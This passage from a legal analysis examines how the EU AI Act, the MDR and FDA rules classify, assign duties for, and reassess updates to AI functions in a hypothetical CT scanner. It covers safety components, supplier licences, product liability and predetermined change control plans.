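The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of them on safety components. Paragraph 1a excludes from that category AI used solely for aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control that are unrelated to safety. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety, so a manufacturer has to consider the effects of failure as well as the feature's purpose. Under paragraph 1c, a product does not meet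 the second condition in Article 6(1) if it needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as some radio interference. This will rarely help the maker of a medical device.

A scanner feature that remembers how each radiographer likes the screen arranged is not a safety component, because if it fails, the radiographer only has to move some windows. Another feature uses a camera to move the table into position automatically. The manufacturer may add it only to save time, but a table that moves at the wrong moment can injure a patient, so the feature is a safety component however it is marketed.

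The Commission's draft makes the same distinction for gas appliances. AI meant to make combustion more efficient is still a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would lead to a cold house or a higher bill.

The changes narrow the meaning of "safety component", which helps makers of convenience features but does little for makers of stand-alone diagnostic software. That software meets the first condition because it is itself a medical device, so calling it "user assistance" for radiologists does not help its maker. It meets the second condition if it is in Class IIa or above.

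It is somewhat unclear how likely harm must be. The Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, refer to failures that "could" endanger people, while the wording in paragraph 1b is "would". The difference is smaller than it looks because the draft also requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm. But a manufacturer with a borderline feature can fairly argue for the narrower "would", and the final guidelines should address this.

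### Classifying the three functions

| Function | Position in the scanner | High-risk from August 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule alert | A device itself if sold as a product with its own purpose, otherwise very probably a safety component | Yes |
| Dose control | Safety component | Yes |
| Appointment sorting | No safety role if it only fills the schedule | No |

The manufacturer might hope to change the nodule alert's legal status by building it into the scanner. If the company never sells the alert separately, it can argue that the alert is just a component of the scanner. It can also argue that the alert assists the radiologist and has no safety function.

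The argument has to overcome the failure test, under which the Commission counts false negatives and false positives as failures and defines endangerment as an increase in hazard. The manufacturer's best answer is that radiologists read every scan anyway, so a patient whose nodule the software misses is no worse off than without the software. But the software is only worth buying if radiologists pay attention to its marks, and a radiologist who relies on them may look less carefully where there are none. False marks can also lead to unnecessary biopsies.

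The alert also keeps its own medical purpose when it is built into the scanner, and the Commission accepts that an embedded AI system can still be a product itself. The alert would very likely be high-risk whichever route an authority chose.

Dose control would be a safety component even if the manufacturer described it as a way to get sharper images, because too much radiation adds to the patient's lifetime risk of cancer and too little can make the scan useless, so the patient needs another. If the manufacturer's stated purpose is to keep exposure low, the function meets both parts of the definition.

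Appointment sorting has no medical purpose as long as it matches free slots with the expected length of each scan. If it fails, patients wait longer and staff get frustrated. The manufacturer would still have general duties under the Act, such as taking measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though since the July amendment it does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

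Whether software that sorts patients for appointments is a medical device depends on what it uses to sort them. If it reads referral letters and moves patients with suspected cancer to the front, a mistake could delay treatment by weeks. The software would probably also have a medical purpose, because it would use information about each patient's illness to influence that patient's care. It could then become a device under Rule 11, even with the word "appointment" in its name.

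The scanner's design can also affect whether the booking software is treated as high-risk AI. If that software shares a processor with the software that reconstructs images, and a crash in one stops the other, a patient could receive a dose of radiation without getting a usable scan. The manufacturer could avoid this by running the booking software on a separate computer, which would cost much less than treating it as high-risk AI.

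### What high-risk status adds to device law

Much of what the AI Act requires will be familiar to device manufacturers. The MDR already requires risk management, a quality management system, clinical evidence, technical documentation and monitoring after release. The MDCG's case for the AI Act is that the MDR covers software but does not explicitly address the risks specific to AI.

| Subject | What the manufacturer already does under the MDR | What the AI Act adds |
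|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Reduces risks to health and safety | Covers risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data | Uses sound clinical data to evaluate the device | Sets criteria for the training, validation and testing data |
| Records | Traces devices through the supply chain | Makes the system record events automatically throughout its life |
| Information | Explains the purpose, operation and limits of the device | Enables the hospital to interpret the output correctly |
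| Human control | Designs the device for safe use | Builds in ways for people to oversee the system |
| Security | Protects the device against unauthorised access | Protects the training data and model against manipulation |
| Monitoring after release | Collects data on safety and performance | Checks, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI |

If a hospital reports that the nodule alert has started to miss nodules, the manufacturer could use the automatic records to compare the alert's performance before and after a change of settings. Without the records, it would have to rely on what staff remember.

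The rule on interactions matters in a scanner with more than one AI function. Lower doses generally produce grainier images. Suppose improved dose control reduces the average dose by 20%, and the alert then finds 87% of nodules instead of 92%. Each function might pass its own tests, because the dose is lower and the alert still works as before on images of the old quality, so only testing the two together would reveal the problem.

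Human oversight must also account for the fact that stopping a device isn't always safe. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, where human intervention at a critical moment could put the patient at risk. The problem is milder in dose control. A radiographer should be able to reject the proposed dose before the scan begins, but interrupting the scan halfway could mean exposing the patient again. The manufacturer has to decide where intervention helps and record its reasons in the risk assessment.

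Hospitals also acquire duties. As deployers, they must monitor how a high-risk system operates and inform the manufacturer where relevant. Device law alone puts most responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer.

### One conformity assessment for both laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer follows the conformity assessment procedure in the MDR, and the notified body includes the AI requirements in that assessment, so the manufacturer does not need separate certificates from separate bodies. The notified body also examines the quality management system required by the AI Act. The manufacturer can combine this system and the technical documentation with those it already has.

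MDCG says that the MDR's sampling rules continue to apply. Before issuing a certificate, the notified body must examine the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each category for Class IIa, and in each narrower group of similar devices for Class IIb. A company with several Class IIa imaging products may therefore get a certificate before the notified body has read the documentation for its nodule alert. The AI Act requires more documentation but doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will read it before release.

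The July amendment lets notified bodies already designated under the MDR assess compliance with the AI requirements if the authorities have checked that they meet certain conditions, including on competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment also created codes that define what each body may assess, with one set for the product law and another for the technology. A body that wanted to assess the nodule alert would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for AI that processes images and video.

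The high-risk requirements were due to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows the postponement to 2 August 2028. The main reasons legislators gave were late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

A manufacturer that follows harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the rest were still in development. A manufacturer currently designing a scanner therefore has to work from the text of the Act on data, records and human oversight.

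| Deadline | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | The Commission publishes guidelines on combining the AI Act's procedures with those in product law |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission adopts rules limiting duplicated duties |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission publishes guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring after release |
| 28 January 2028 | Existing notified bodies apply for designation under the AI Act |
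| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements apply to AI in medical devices |

A scanner type already lawfully on sale by the last of these dates can have longer to comply, unless its design changes significantly.

### The dispute over double regulation

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections, and the difference between them is central to a long debate about medical devices. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and the IVDR. Section B covers the laws for products such as vehicles and aircraft, and those laws are supposed to take over the Act's requirements because most of the Act does not apply to these products directly.

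During the negotiations on the July amendment, the European Parliament sought to move medical devices to Section B, which would have given manufacturers one main law to follow. The final amendment moved only machinery, so medical devices stayed in Section A. *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) lists the removal of double regulation among the results of the political agreement in May, which is accurate for machinery but not for medical devices.

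AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the consumer organisation BEUC thought the wider agreement weakened important protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. At a conference in Barcelona covered by RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, experts continued to ask for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

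The case for Section B is strongest where the two laws have nearly the same requirements. A manufacturer that already has a risk management system and a detailed technical file gains little from checking them against a second list. Lawyers and notified bodies also spend time disagreeing over differences in wording, without making the scanner safer.

Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale*, sees a deeper problem in how differently device law and the AI Act are built. Device law relies only on the manufacturer's declared purpose. The July amendment brought the AI Act somewhat closer, since a safety function now depends on declared purpose too. But the Act's failure test still depends on what could happen to the patient, whatever the manufacturer declared.

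The argument for keeping medical devices in Section A is that the MDR has no real equivalent of some AI Act requirements, especially those on training data, automatic records and discrimination. Moving devices to Section B would not necessarily remove these requirements. For machinery, the Commission must write the relevant ones into machinery law by August 2028. But such a transfer can drop protections such as the duties of deployers, which are not on the list of provisions that machinery law must reflect. A similar list for medical devices could end the hospital's duty under the AI Act to monitor its nodule alert.

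Legislators offered device manufacturers a compromise in Article 2(13) of the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 it will limit for particular high-risk systems. It may limit a duty only if product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and the Act's overall level of protection does not fall.

The AI Act's requirements on risk management, technical documentation and quality management are the obvious candidates for the Commission to drop under Article 2(13). It would be much harder to show that the MDR gives equivalent protection against biased training data. The Commission's power does not cover Article 72, on monitoring after release, even though the MDR has extensive rules on the same subject. Both sets of monitoring rules therefore still apply, though manufacturers can combine the two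 plans.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to the Commission's rules, and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopts the rules on the last permitted day, they may not enter into force until early February 2028. Manufacturers would then have about six months to adjust before the high-risk requirements apply, which is very little time for a product that takes years to design.

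This dispute continues in the reform of device law. The Commission's proposal of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would move the MDR and the IVDR to Section B and relax the in-house exemption. It is not yet law, so medical devices remain in Section A.

If the move succeeds, Article 2(13) will have little effect on medical devices, because the duties it can limit will no longer apply to them directly. The move would also take device studies out of Article 60, which would end the uncertainty over whether the live test on 500 patients needs to meet both sets of conditions.

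The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11, making Class I the starting point for more medical software. This could matter as much as the move between sections, because software that no longer needed a notified body would generally not be high-risk under Article 6(1). A change to device law could therefore remove software from the high-risk category without any change to the AI Act.

Moving devices to Section B would make the rules easier to follow, but it would be a mistake to do so before the Commission has shown how the MDR would take over the requirements on data and oversight. A manufacturer planning a scanner for 2028 should assume that it will have to meet those requirements in some form. It will need mostly the same records either way, and it cannot easily recreate them later.

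### How the FDA reviews a product with several functions

The FDA looks at a product's functions one by one. Its *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses images has three functions, and the agency may treat each differently. American device law has no separate high-risk category for AI, so a tool can't enter one by becoming part of a scanner.

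The FDA reviews the functions that need clearance or approval. It does not review functions that are not devices, that are exempt from advance review, or for which it has chosen not to enforce the requirements. But section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency assess how software outside the device definition affects a device function, and FDA guidance treats the other unreviewed functions similarly.

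The manufacturer first assesses whether the unreviewed function affects the one under review and, if so, whether the effect could increase risk or make the device perform worse. If it could, the submission should describe the effect and explain how the manufacturer has dealt with it. The submission should also cover a helpful effect if the manufacturer wants to advertise it.

Software that controls a scanner's X-ray dose helps to operate the X-ray source, so the FDA would review it as part of the scanner. Software that alerts clinicians to nodules has its own diagnostic use and needs its own authorisation, either in the scanner's submission or in a separate one. Adding it to a scanner that is already cleared does not extend the scanner's clearance to cover it.

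Appointment sorting is the easiest of the three cases, because Congress mentioned appointment schedules when it excluded administrative software from the definition of a device. The FDA could still ask about the shared processor. If a crash in the booking software can interrupt a scan, the manufacturer has to address that risk in the scanner's submission, even though the booking software needs no clearance. The agency encourages companies to design products so that these functions are separate, so the separate computer that helps in Europe would also help in the United States.

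## Who carries the duties when one party's model goes into another's device

When the scanner with the built-in nodule detector goes on sale, the scanner manufacturer takes on nearly all the duties under product law, even though the hospital designed the detector. In the European Union, the hospital will still owe the manufacturer information and technical access, and it may have to compensate a patient whom the detector harms. American device law imposes few duties on suppliers like the hospital and makes the manufacturer responsible for choosing and checking them.

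### The name on the scanner

Article 25(3) of the AI Act covers high-risk AI that is a safety component of a medical device or another product in Section A of Annex I. The product's manufacturer counts as the AI's provider if the AI reaches the market together with the product or enters service after the product has gone on sale, in either case under the manufacturer's name or trademark. The second case would apply if the scanner company sold the nodule alert under its own name a year later as a paid update.

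If an authority treated the alert as a separate device, Article 25(3) would not apply. The scanner company would normally still be the provider, because it markets the alert under its own name.

The manufacturer cannot transfer the provider's role back to the hospital by contract. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the rule on companies that put their name on someone else's high-risk system lets the parties allocate the obligations differently, but Article 25(3) has no such wording. The manufacturer can pay the hospital to write part of the technical documentation, but the manufacturer remains responsible to the authorities for what the hospital writes.

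Branding could complicate this. Suppose the hospital wants recognition, so the scanner's screen shows the alert under the hospital's trademark. It would then be unclear whether the alert had reached the market under the scanner company's name. The hospital might be the provider of the alert, while the scanner company was the manufacturer of the scanner. MDCG equates the manufacturer with the provider and does not discuss such a split. Crediting the hospital in the manual instead would be much safer.

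Article 25 starts to apply to AI in medical devices in August 2028, with the other high-risk provisions. The Commission would find it hard to use Article 2(13) to limit the supplier's duties, because the MDR has nothing very similar to them. A licence signed now will probably still be in force in 2028, so the parties should write it with Article 25 in mind.

### What the hospital owes the manufacturer

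Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. Both parties must ensure that the agreement specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Union's July amendment added AI models to the list, so the paragraph now clearly covers a hospital that supplies only weights.

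The Act does not define how much access is enough, but Article 25(2) is a useful guide. It applies when a new provider takes over responsibility for a system someone else has already released. Since July it has listed what the first provider must supply where relevant: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. Article 25(2) probably does not bind the hospital directly, because MDCG does not regard an in-house detector as high-risk and the scanner company is not changing its purpose. The parties can still copy the list into their agreement.

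For the detector, the documentation would cover how the hospital chose and labelled its 40,000 scans, and the results of the silent trial and the live test. The known failures would include the nodules it misses on images from the older scanner. The manufacturer needs enough technical access to run the model on images from its own machines and see the score behind each mark, as well as the scores that fell just short of producing a mark. It may not need to inspect the weights, since a sealed copy that accepts test scans and returns scores could be enough.

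The hospital may worry about trade secrets. Article 25(5) expressly protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. Although trade secret law still exists, a supplier would be unwise to assume that it can withhold necessary information by marking it confidential. A better solution is a confidentiality clause that lets the manufacturer show the material to its notified body and to authorities. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, free of charge.

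Third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from having to make an agreement with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer uses open-source code that finds the outline of the lungs, it has to establish for itself how well the code works.

The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. Whether it covers narrow ones is less clear, because the July amendment added "AI model" to the main rule but not to the exception. However, there would be no need to exclude general-purpose models from an exception for "components" if models could not be components, so a university that publishes nodule-detection weights under an open licence is probably exempt. It could not rely on the exception for a separate, paid version that it supplied privately to the scanner company.

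### Building on a general-purpose model

Suppose the manufacturer adds a feature that drafts the paragraph about each nodule in the radiologist's report. It builds the feature on a large language model that it rents from an AI company. The manufacturer is the provider of the drafting feature, and the AI company remains the provider of the model.

The AI company has its own duties under Article 53 of the AI Act, which began to apply in August 2025 and do not depend on whether a customer's product is high-risk. It must give businesses that want to build on the model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their obligations. The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII, include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the acceptable-use policy, the technical means of integrating the model, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs and,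 where applicable, the type and origin of the training data.

A notified body will want to know much more than Annex XII requires the AI company to provide. For example, the company does not have to measure how often its model reports a 6 mm nodule as 9 mm, or writes "left lung" when the scan shows the right. The manufacturer has to test this itself, on reports and scans like those of its customers. It also has to address its inability to inspect most of the training data. Good test results would be strong evidence that the feature is safe, but it is unsettled whether they would satisfy the AI Act's separate criteria for training data.

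From August 2028, Article 25(4) will also require a written agreement with the AI company. The rules fit openly released models badly. Article 53 excuses their developers from supplying the documentation, unless the model is in the Act's "systemic risk" category for the most capable models. Article 25(4) has no such exception for general-purpose models, even though a developer that posts its weights publicly may never learn that a scanner company has used them. A device maker should contact the developer before building on an open model, and use a different model if the developer will not sign an agreement.

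Neither article obliges an AI company to accept medical customers, and the company's acceptable-use policy may forbid using its model for diagnosis. A supplier that does accept them may still retire old versions on its own schedule, so the manufacturer needs a contractual right to keep using the version it tested.

### Parts and suppliers under the MDR

The MDR regulates suppliers mainly through the manufacturer. Article 10(9) requires the manufacturer's quality management system to cover the selection and control of suppliers and subcontractors. The technical documentation must identify all the sites where design and manufacturing take place, including those of suppliers and subcontractors. The hospital's research offices could therefore appear in the scanner's technical documentation.

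Auditors may visit those offices. A notified body must audit the manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and, where appropriate, may do the same to its suppliers. National authorities can also inspect suppliers. The hospital did most of the design work on the nodule alert, so an auditor would have good reason to visit it.

Whether a supplied model is itself a device depends on what the supplier delivers and for what purpose. If the hospital supplies weights solely for the scanner company to build into its product, the model is a part, and the scanner's conformity assessment covers it. If the hospital sells other hospitals a complete program under its own name, with instructions for radiologists, that program is a device and the hospital needs a CE mark for it, even if it runs on only one make of scanner. The scanner company could then sell the marked program alongside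 its scanner, with the hospital remaining the program's manufacturer. The scanner company would still have to make sure that the two products worked safely together.

Under Article 23, a company that sells an item to replace a defective or worn part must ensure that the item does not make the device less safe or effective, and must keep evidence of this. If the item significantly changes the device's performance, safety characteristics or intended purpose, it counts as a device itself. Software can be defective, though it does not wear out. If a third party sold scanner owners a replacement nodule model that found twice as many small nodules, the model would be a new device.

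### Component makers in the United States

The *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) defines a component as any raw material, part, software or similar item intended to be included in the finished device. Model weights that a hospital supplies for a manufacturer to build into a scanner fit this definition well. The regulation does not apply to component makers, although it encourages them to consider it.

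A complete detector may count as a finished device, meaning one that is "suitable for use or capable of functioning", even if nobody has packaged or labelled it. In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the FDA explains that companies cannot avoid the rules by pointing to a minor remaining step, such as inserting software. If the hospital delivers a program that reads scans and displays marks, and the manufacturer adds only a logo, the hospital has probably made a finished device and needs its own quality system. The FDA also treats accessories as finished devices.

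Registration works similarly. Section 807.65(a), reproduced in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, exempts manufacturers of components used in assembling a device if they have no other reason to register. FDA interprets this exemption narrowly in its *CPG Sec. 300.100 Inspection of Manufacturers of Device Components* (1987). The components must be the manufacturer's only products with health care applications, and it must sell them only to other manufacturers. A university hospital that also sells a surgical instrument would not meet the first condition.

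A company must also register if its component is ready for a health-related use and the company packages or labels it to be sold for that use. Examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Who must register and submit a device list?* include blood filters and dialysis tubing. According to the FDA, the exemption can still cover such components if the maker markets them only to registered device companies for further processing.

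### How the device maker has to control its supplier

The American quality rule now incorporates the standard ISO 13485, which requires written quality agreements for outsourced work. Where applicable, a supplier must also agree in writing to notify the buyer before making changes that affect whether its product meets the buyer's requirements.

The device maker must assess whether each supplier can provide an acceptable product, even if it checks everything on arrival. If the device maker cannot audit a supplier, the FDA suggests reviewing past data, monitoring trends, and inspecting and testing what the supplier delivers. The agency also warns that a supplier's quality certificate may not be enough without further evaluation.

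FDA inspectors have authority to visit component makers but rarely do so outside premarket approval reviews. Under *Program 7382.850*, FDA's instructions for device inspections, an inspector who finds a problem at a component maker during such a review should not give that company a Form 483, the usual list of objections, but should investigate further at the company that makes the finished device and cite the problem there. The scanner manufacturer could therefore receive an objection about how a hospital's data scientists kept their records.

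It is also harder now for the manufacturer to keep a supplier's problems from FDA. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) confirms that investigators may now read supplier audit reports, which the previous rule exempted from review. If the manufacturer's audit noted that the hospital had lost its list of test scans, an investigator can ask what the manufacturer did about it.

The FDA maintains that it could extend the quality rule to component makers, because the statutory definition of a device includes components. It has chosen not to, but it accepts that manufacturers may impose the rule on suppliers by contract. This works well for a metal bracket, which the buyer can measure on delivery, but less well for a trained model, because the buyer cannot tell from the weights whether the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. Europe's Article 25(4) is the better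 rule here because it also requires the supplier to agree on what information it will provide. In the United States, the manufacturer has to rely on its bargaining power to get the same promise.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Device law and the AI Act mainly set conditions for selling and using a product, so a patient who wants compensation has to rely on liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products released earlier, even if identical, stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

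The new directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for death, injury and certain other damage that a defect causes. The patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component, which can be intangible, is also liable if the device maker integrated the component or agreed to its integration, and the component made the finished product defective. The directive does not regard mere information as a product, but the hospital would have a weak argument that this covers weights that run inside a scanner and determine where the marks go.

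A detector is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No detector finds every nodule, so a missed nodule does not prove a defect. The patient would have a stronger case if the detector regularly missed nodules on one type of image and nobody had warned radiologists. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they fail to do so, the court must presume a defect, although they can try to rebut the presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The hospital and the manufacturer could therefore lose a lawsuit, as well as a certificate, because of poor records.

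Suppose the manufacturer reduces the scanner's X-ray dose, and the grainier images cause the alert to miss a cancer. The hospital has a defence if the defect is due to the scanner's design or to instructions the manufacturer gave it. That defence is much easier to use if the licence states the range of doses on which the hospital tested the model.

If the hospital and the manufacturer are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards €600,000 and the licence limits the hospital's share to €100,000. The patient can still collect all €600,000 from the hospital, because the limit binds only the hospital and the manufacturer. The hospital then has to recover €500,000 from the manufacturer, and bears the loss if the manufacturer is insolvent.

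Under the directive, a device maker can agree not to reclaim compensation from a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it released the software. A spin-off company with 20 employees might qualify, unlike a large university hospital. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a scanner, the manufacturer can be liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

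### The terms a licence needs

| Term | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Who is the manufacturer and provider, and whose name appears on the product | Each party may leave the conformity assessment to the other, and the hospital may become the provider by accident |
| The exact version of the model and its permitted purpose | The manufacturer cannot show that the model in the scanner is the one the hospital tested |
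| Training and test records, with permission to show them to notified bodies and regulators | The technical documentation has gaps that later testing may not fill |
| Known failures, and the types of image on which the hospital tested the model | The risk assessment omits them, and the hospital may lose its defence that the scanner's design was at fault |
| Access for testing and audits | The manufacturer cannot check the hospital's figures or show that it controls its supplier |
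| Notice before any change | A different model may reach patients before anyone has assessed it |
| Fault reports in both directions, with deadlines | One party keeps using or selling a detector that the other knows to be faulty |
| Confirmation that the hospital used the scans lawfully | The manufacturer may pay for a model that it cannot lawfully use |
| Shares of any compensation, and insurance | Whichever party the patient sues pays first and may have to go to court to recover the other's share |
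| Continued use and storage of records after the licence ends | The manufacturer may lose the model, or the evidence for it, while scanners are still in use |

The deadlines for fault reports need to be short, because under the MDR a manufacturer has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and 10 if a patient has died. If the hospital promises only to answer technical questions within 30 days, its answer could arrive after the manufacturer's deadline. The scanner company also has to tell the hospital about faults its customers discover, because the hospital may still be running its own copy of the detector.

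The parties should agree early on what happens when the licence ends. A research group can close when its grant runs out, while a CT scanner may remain in use for a decade or more. The manufacturer needs the right to keep supporting scanners it has already sold, and a copy of the development records stored independently of the hospital's servers. The MDR's ten-year minimum for keeping technical documentation may be too short, because the new liability directive allows a patient whose injury was slow to emerge up to 25 years from the scanner's release to bring a claim.

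## When an update, retraining or new use restarts the assessment

A released tool can go back into development without leaving the market. The scanner manufacturer might sell version 1 of the nodule alert while its engineers train version 2 on newer scans. The company still has all its duties for version 1, including monitoring it and reporting faults. Before the company installs version 2 in customers' scanners, it must decide whether the change needs a new assessment.

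Makers of general AI products often test new versions on their customers. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes companies that send randomly chosen users to an updated model or give selected organisations a private preview. A scanner manufacturer that sends one scan in ten to an unassessed version 2, and shows radiologists its marks to see how well they work, is running a clinical investigation in Europe and a device study under Part 812 in the United States.

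The AI Act's exemption for development covers work on a system before its release, so it is unclear how far it applies to updates. If version 2 differs enough to count as a new system, the exemption clearly covers its development. If the change is small, version 2 is arguably the same system as version 1, which is already on sale, so the exemption may not apply. It would be odd to exempt work on a major update but not a minor one. The question makes little practical difference, because the manufacturer has to control design changes through its quality system either way.

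### Which changes need fresh assessment

| Rule | Change that triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | A change outside the initial assessment that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose | New conformity assessment |
| MDR, Annex IX, for devices with their own technical documentation certificate, mainly Class III | A change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use | The notified body adds a supplement to the certificate or requires a new assessment |
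| MDR, Annex IX, for most other devices that need a notified body | A substantial change to the quality system or the range of devices | The notified body reviews the change and decides whether to audit |
| US, section 807.81(a)(3) | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | New 510(k) |
| US, section 814.39(a), for devices with premarket approval | A change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions | Supplement to the approval |

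Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. According to MDCG, this applies whether the provider sells the modified system to new customers or only updates systems already in use, so an update to 500 installed scanners can require a new assessment.

Schnurr points out that under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that changes a product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Software updates also count as maintenance under the Guide if they do not affect compliance.

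It is less clear whether an improvement counts as a substantial modification. Suppose retraining raises the alert's sensitivity (the share of nodules it finds) from 92% to 94%. The Blue Guide's test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk, and a uniform improvement does neither. The AI Act refers to a change that "affects" compliance, which could include a change for the better. The Blue Guide's approach makes more sense, but overall sensitivity can rise while falling for some patients. If the retrained version finds more nodules in men but fewer in women, the risk has risen for women.

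Under the MDR, the nodule alert probably falls in Class IIa or IIb, so the table's third row applies. The manufacturer's contract with its notified body also sets out which changes to design, purpose or claims the manufacturer must report. The phrase "significant change" comes from a narrower rule in Article 120. That rule lets devices certified under the old directives stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if their design and purpose do not change significantly. Schnurr suggests that MDCG's guidance on the rule, which has a flowchart and software examples, could serve as a model for the AI Act.

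In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its promised guidelines on substantial modification. MDCG calls the term an autonomous concept of the AI Act and plans to assess how it applies to devices once the guidelines are out. Until then, a manufacturer cannot assume that a change its notified body accepts under the MDR is also minor under the AI Act.

An update to one product can also cause problems in another that has not changed. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a separate ward system uses the score to set its alarm threshold. The first supplier recalibrates its model on newer patients, so the same score now indicates a slightly different risk. The ward system may then work less well, although neither product has undergone a substantial modification. Because the hospital connected the two systems, it should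 ask both suppliers for notice of updates and test the combination again.

In the United States, a new version of a nodule detector has gone through its own 510(k). Innolitics' *syngo.CT Lung CAD (Version VD30)* summarises a study comparing VD30 with the earlier VD20. In its mode for solid nodules, VD30 made significantly fewer false marks than VD20, and its sensitivity was not worse by more than a set margin.

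### Change plans that regulators review in advance

A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model can ask the FDA for permission before it knows what the retrained model will look like, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI, and a separate draft, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, covers medical devices in general.

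According to the 2024 edition of the FDA's AI guidance, a plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes planned. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol and records each change in its quality system.

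The device must keep its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on the same kind of image to improve accuracy and making the device compatible with more scanner models. The FDA will also consider automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but it treats automatic updates as more complex and suggests setting firm limits on them.

Two of the agency's hypothetical cases show when a company with a plan still needs a new submission. In the first, software flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and the plan covers retraining and additional X-ray machines. The company finds that it can train the model to spot collapsed lungs equally well, but it needs a new submission to add that function, however accurate it is. In the second, the plan allows a company to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but when the company does so, it has to use a different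 reference standard (the answers against which it judges the model) from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission because it did not make the change in the agreed way.

Releasing a significant change outside the plan would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek seizure or an injunction. The agency recommends telling users in the labelling that a device has a plan. For one type of radiology device, a regulation in the eCFR requires this statement.

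### A plan for the nodule alert

Suppose the scanner manufacturer wants to retrain the alert once a year. It sets aside a fixed test set of 1,000 scans from 1,000 patients, at five hospitals that supply no training data. Of these scans, 600 show one nodule each. The plan allows the company to release a retrained model only if:

- the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is at least 88%
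- it makes no more than one false mark per scan on average
- it finds at least 85% of the nodules on each make of scanner
- its purpose, type of input and basic design stay the same.

The confidence interval allows for chance in which nodules ended up in the test set. If a model finds a share *p* of *n* nodules, the lower end of the interval is roughly *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 600 nodules, a model has to find at least 543 to pass.

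| Model | Nodules found | Sensitivity | Lower end of interval | False marks per scan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 552 | 92.0% | 89.8% | 0.9 | Already on sale |
| Candidate A | 558 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 0.7 | Passes if it also meets the other conditions |
| Candidate B | 534 | 89.0% | 86.5% | 0.5 | Fails |

Candidate B has the fewest false marks and a measured sensitivity above 88%, but the company cannot rule out that the true sensitivity is below 88%. The company has to record the failure and keep the current version on sale. If it thinks that having fewer false marks justifies missing some nodules, it can argue this in a new 510(k).

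The performance floor stays the same from year to year to limit how far small losses can add up. If the plan compared each model only with the one before and allowed a drop of two percentage points each time, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 86% in three updates. The FDA therefore expects a comparison with both the original device and the latest version.

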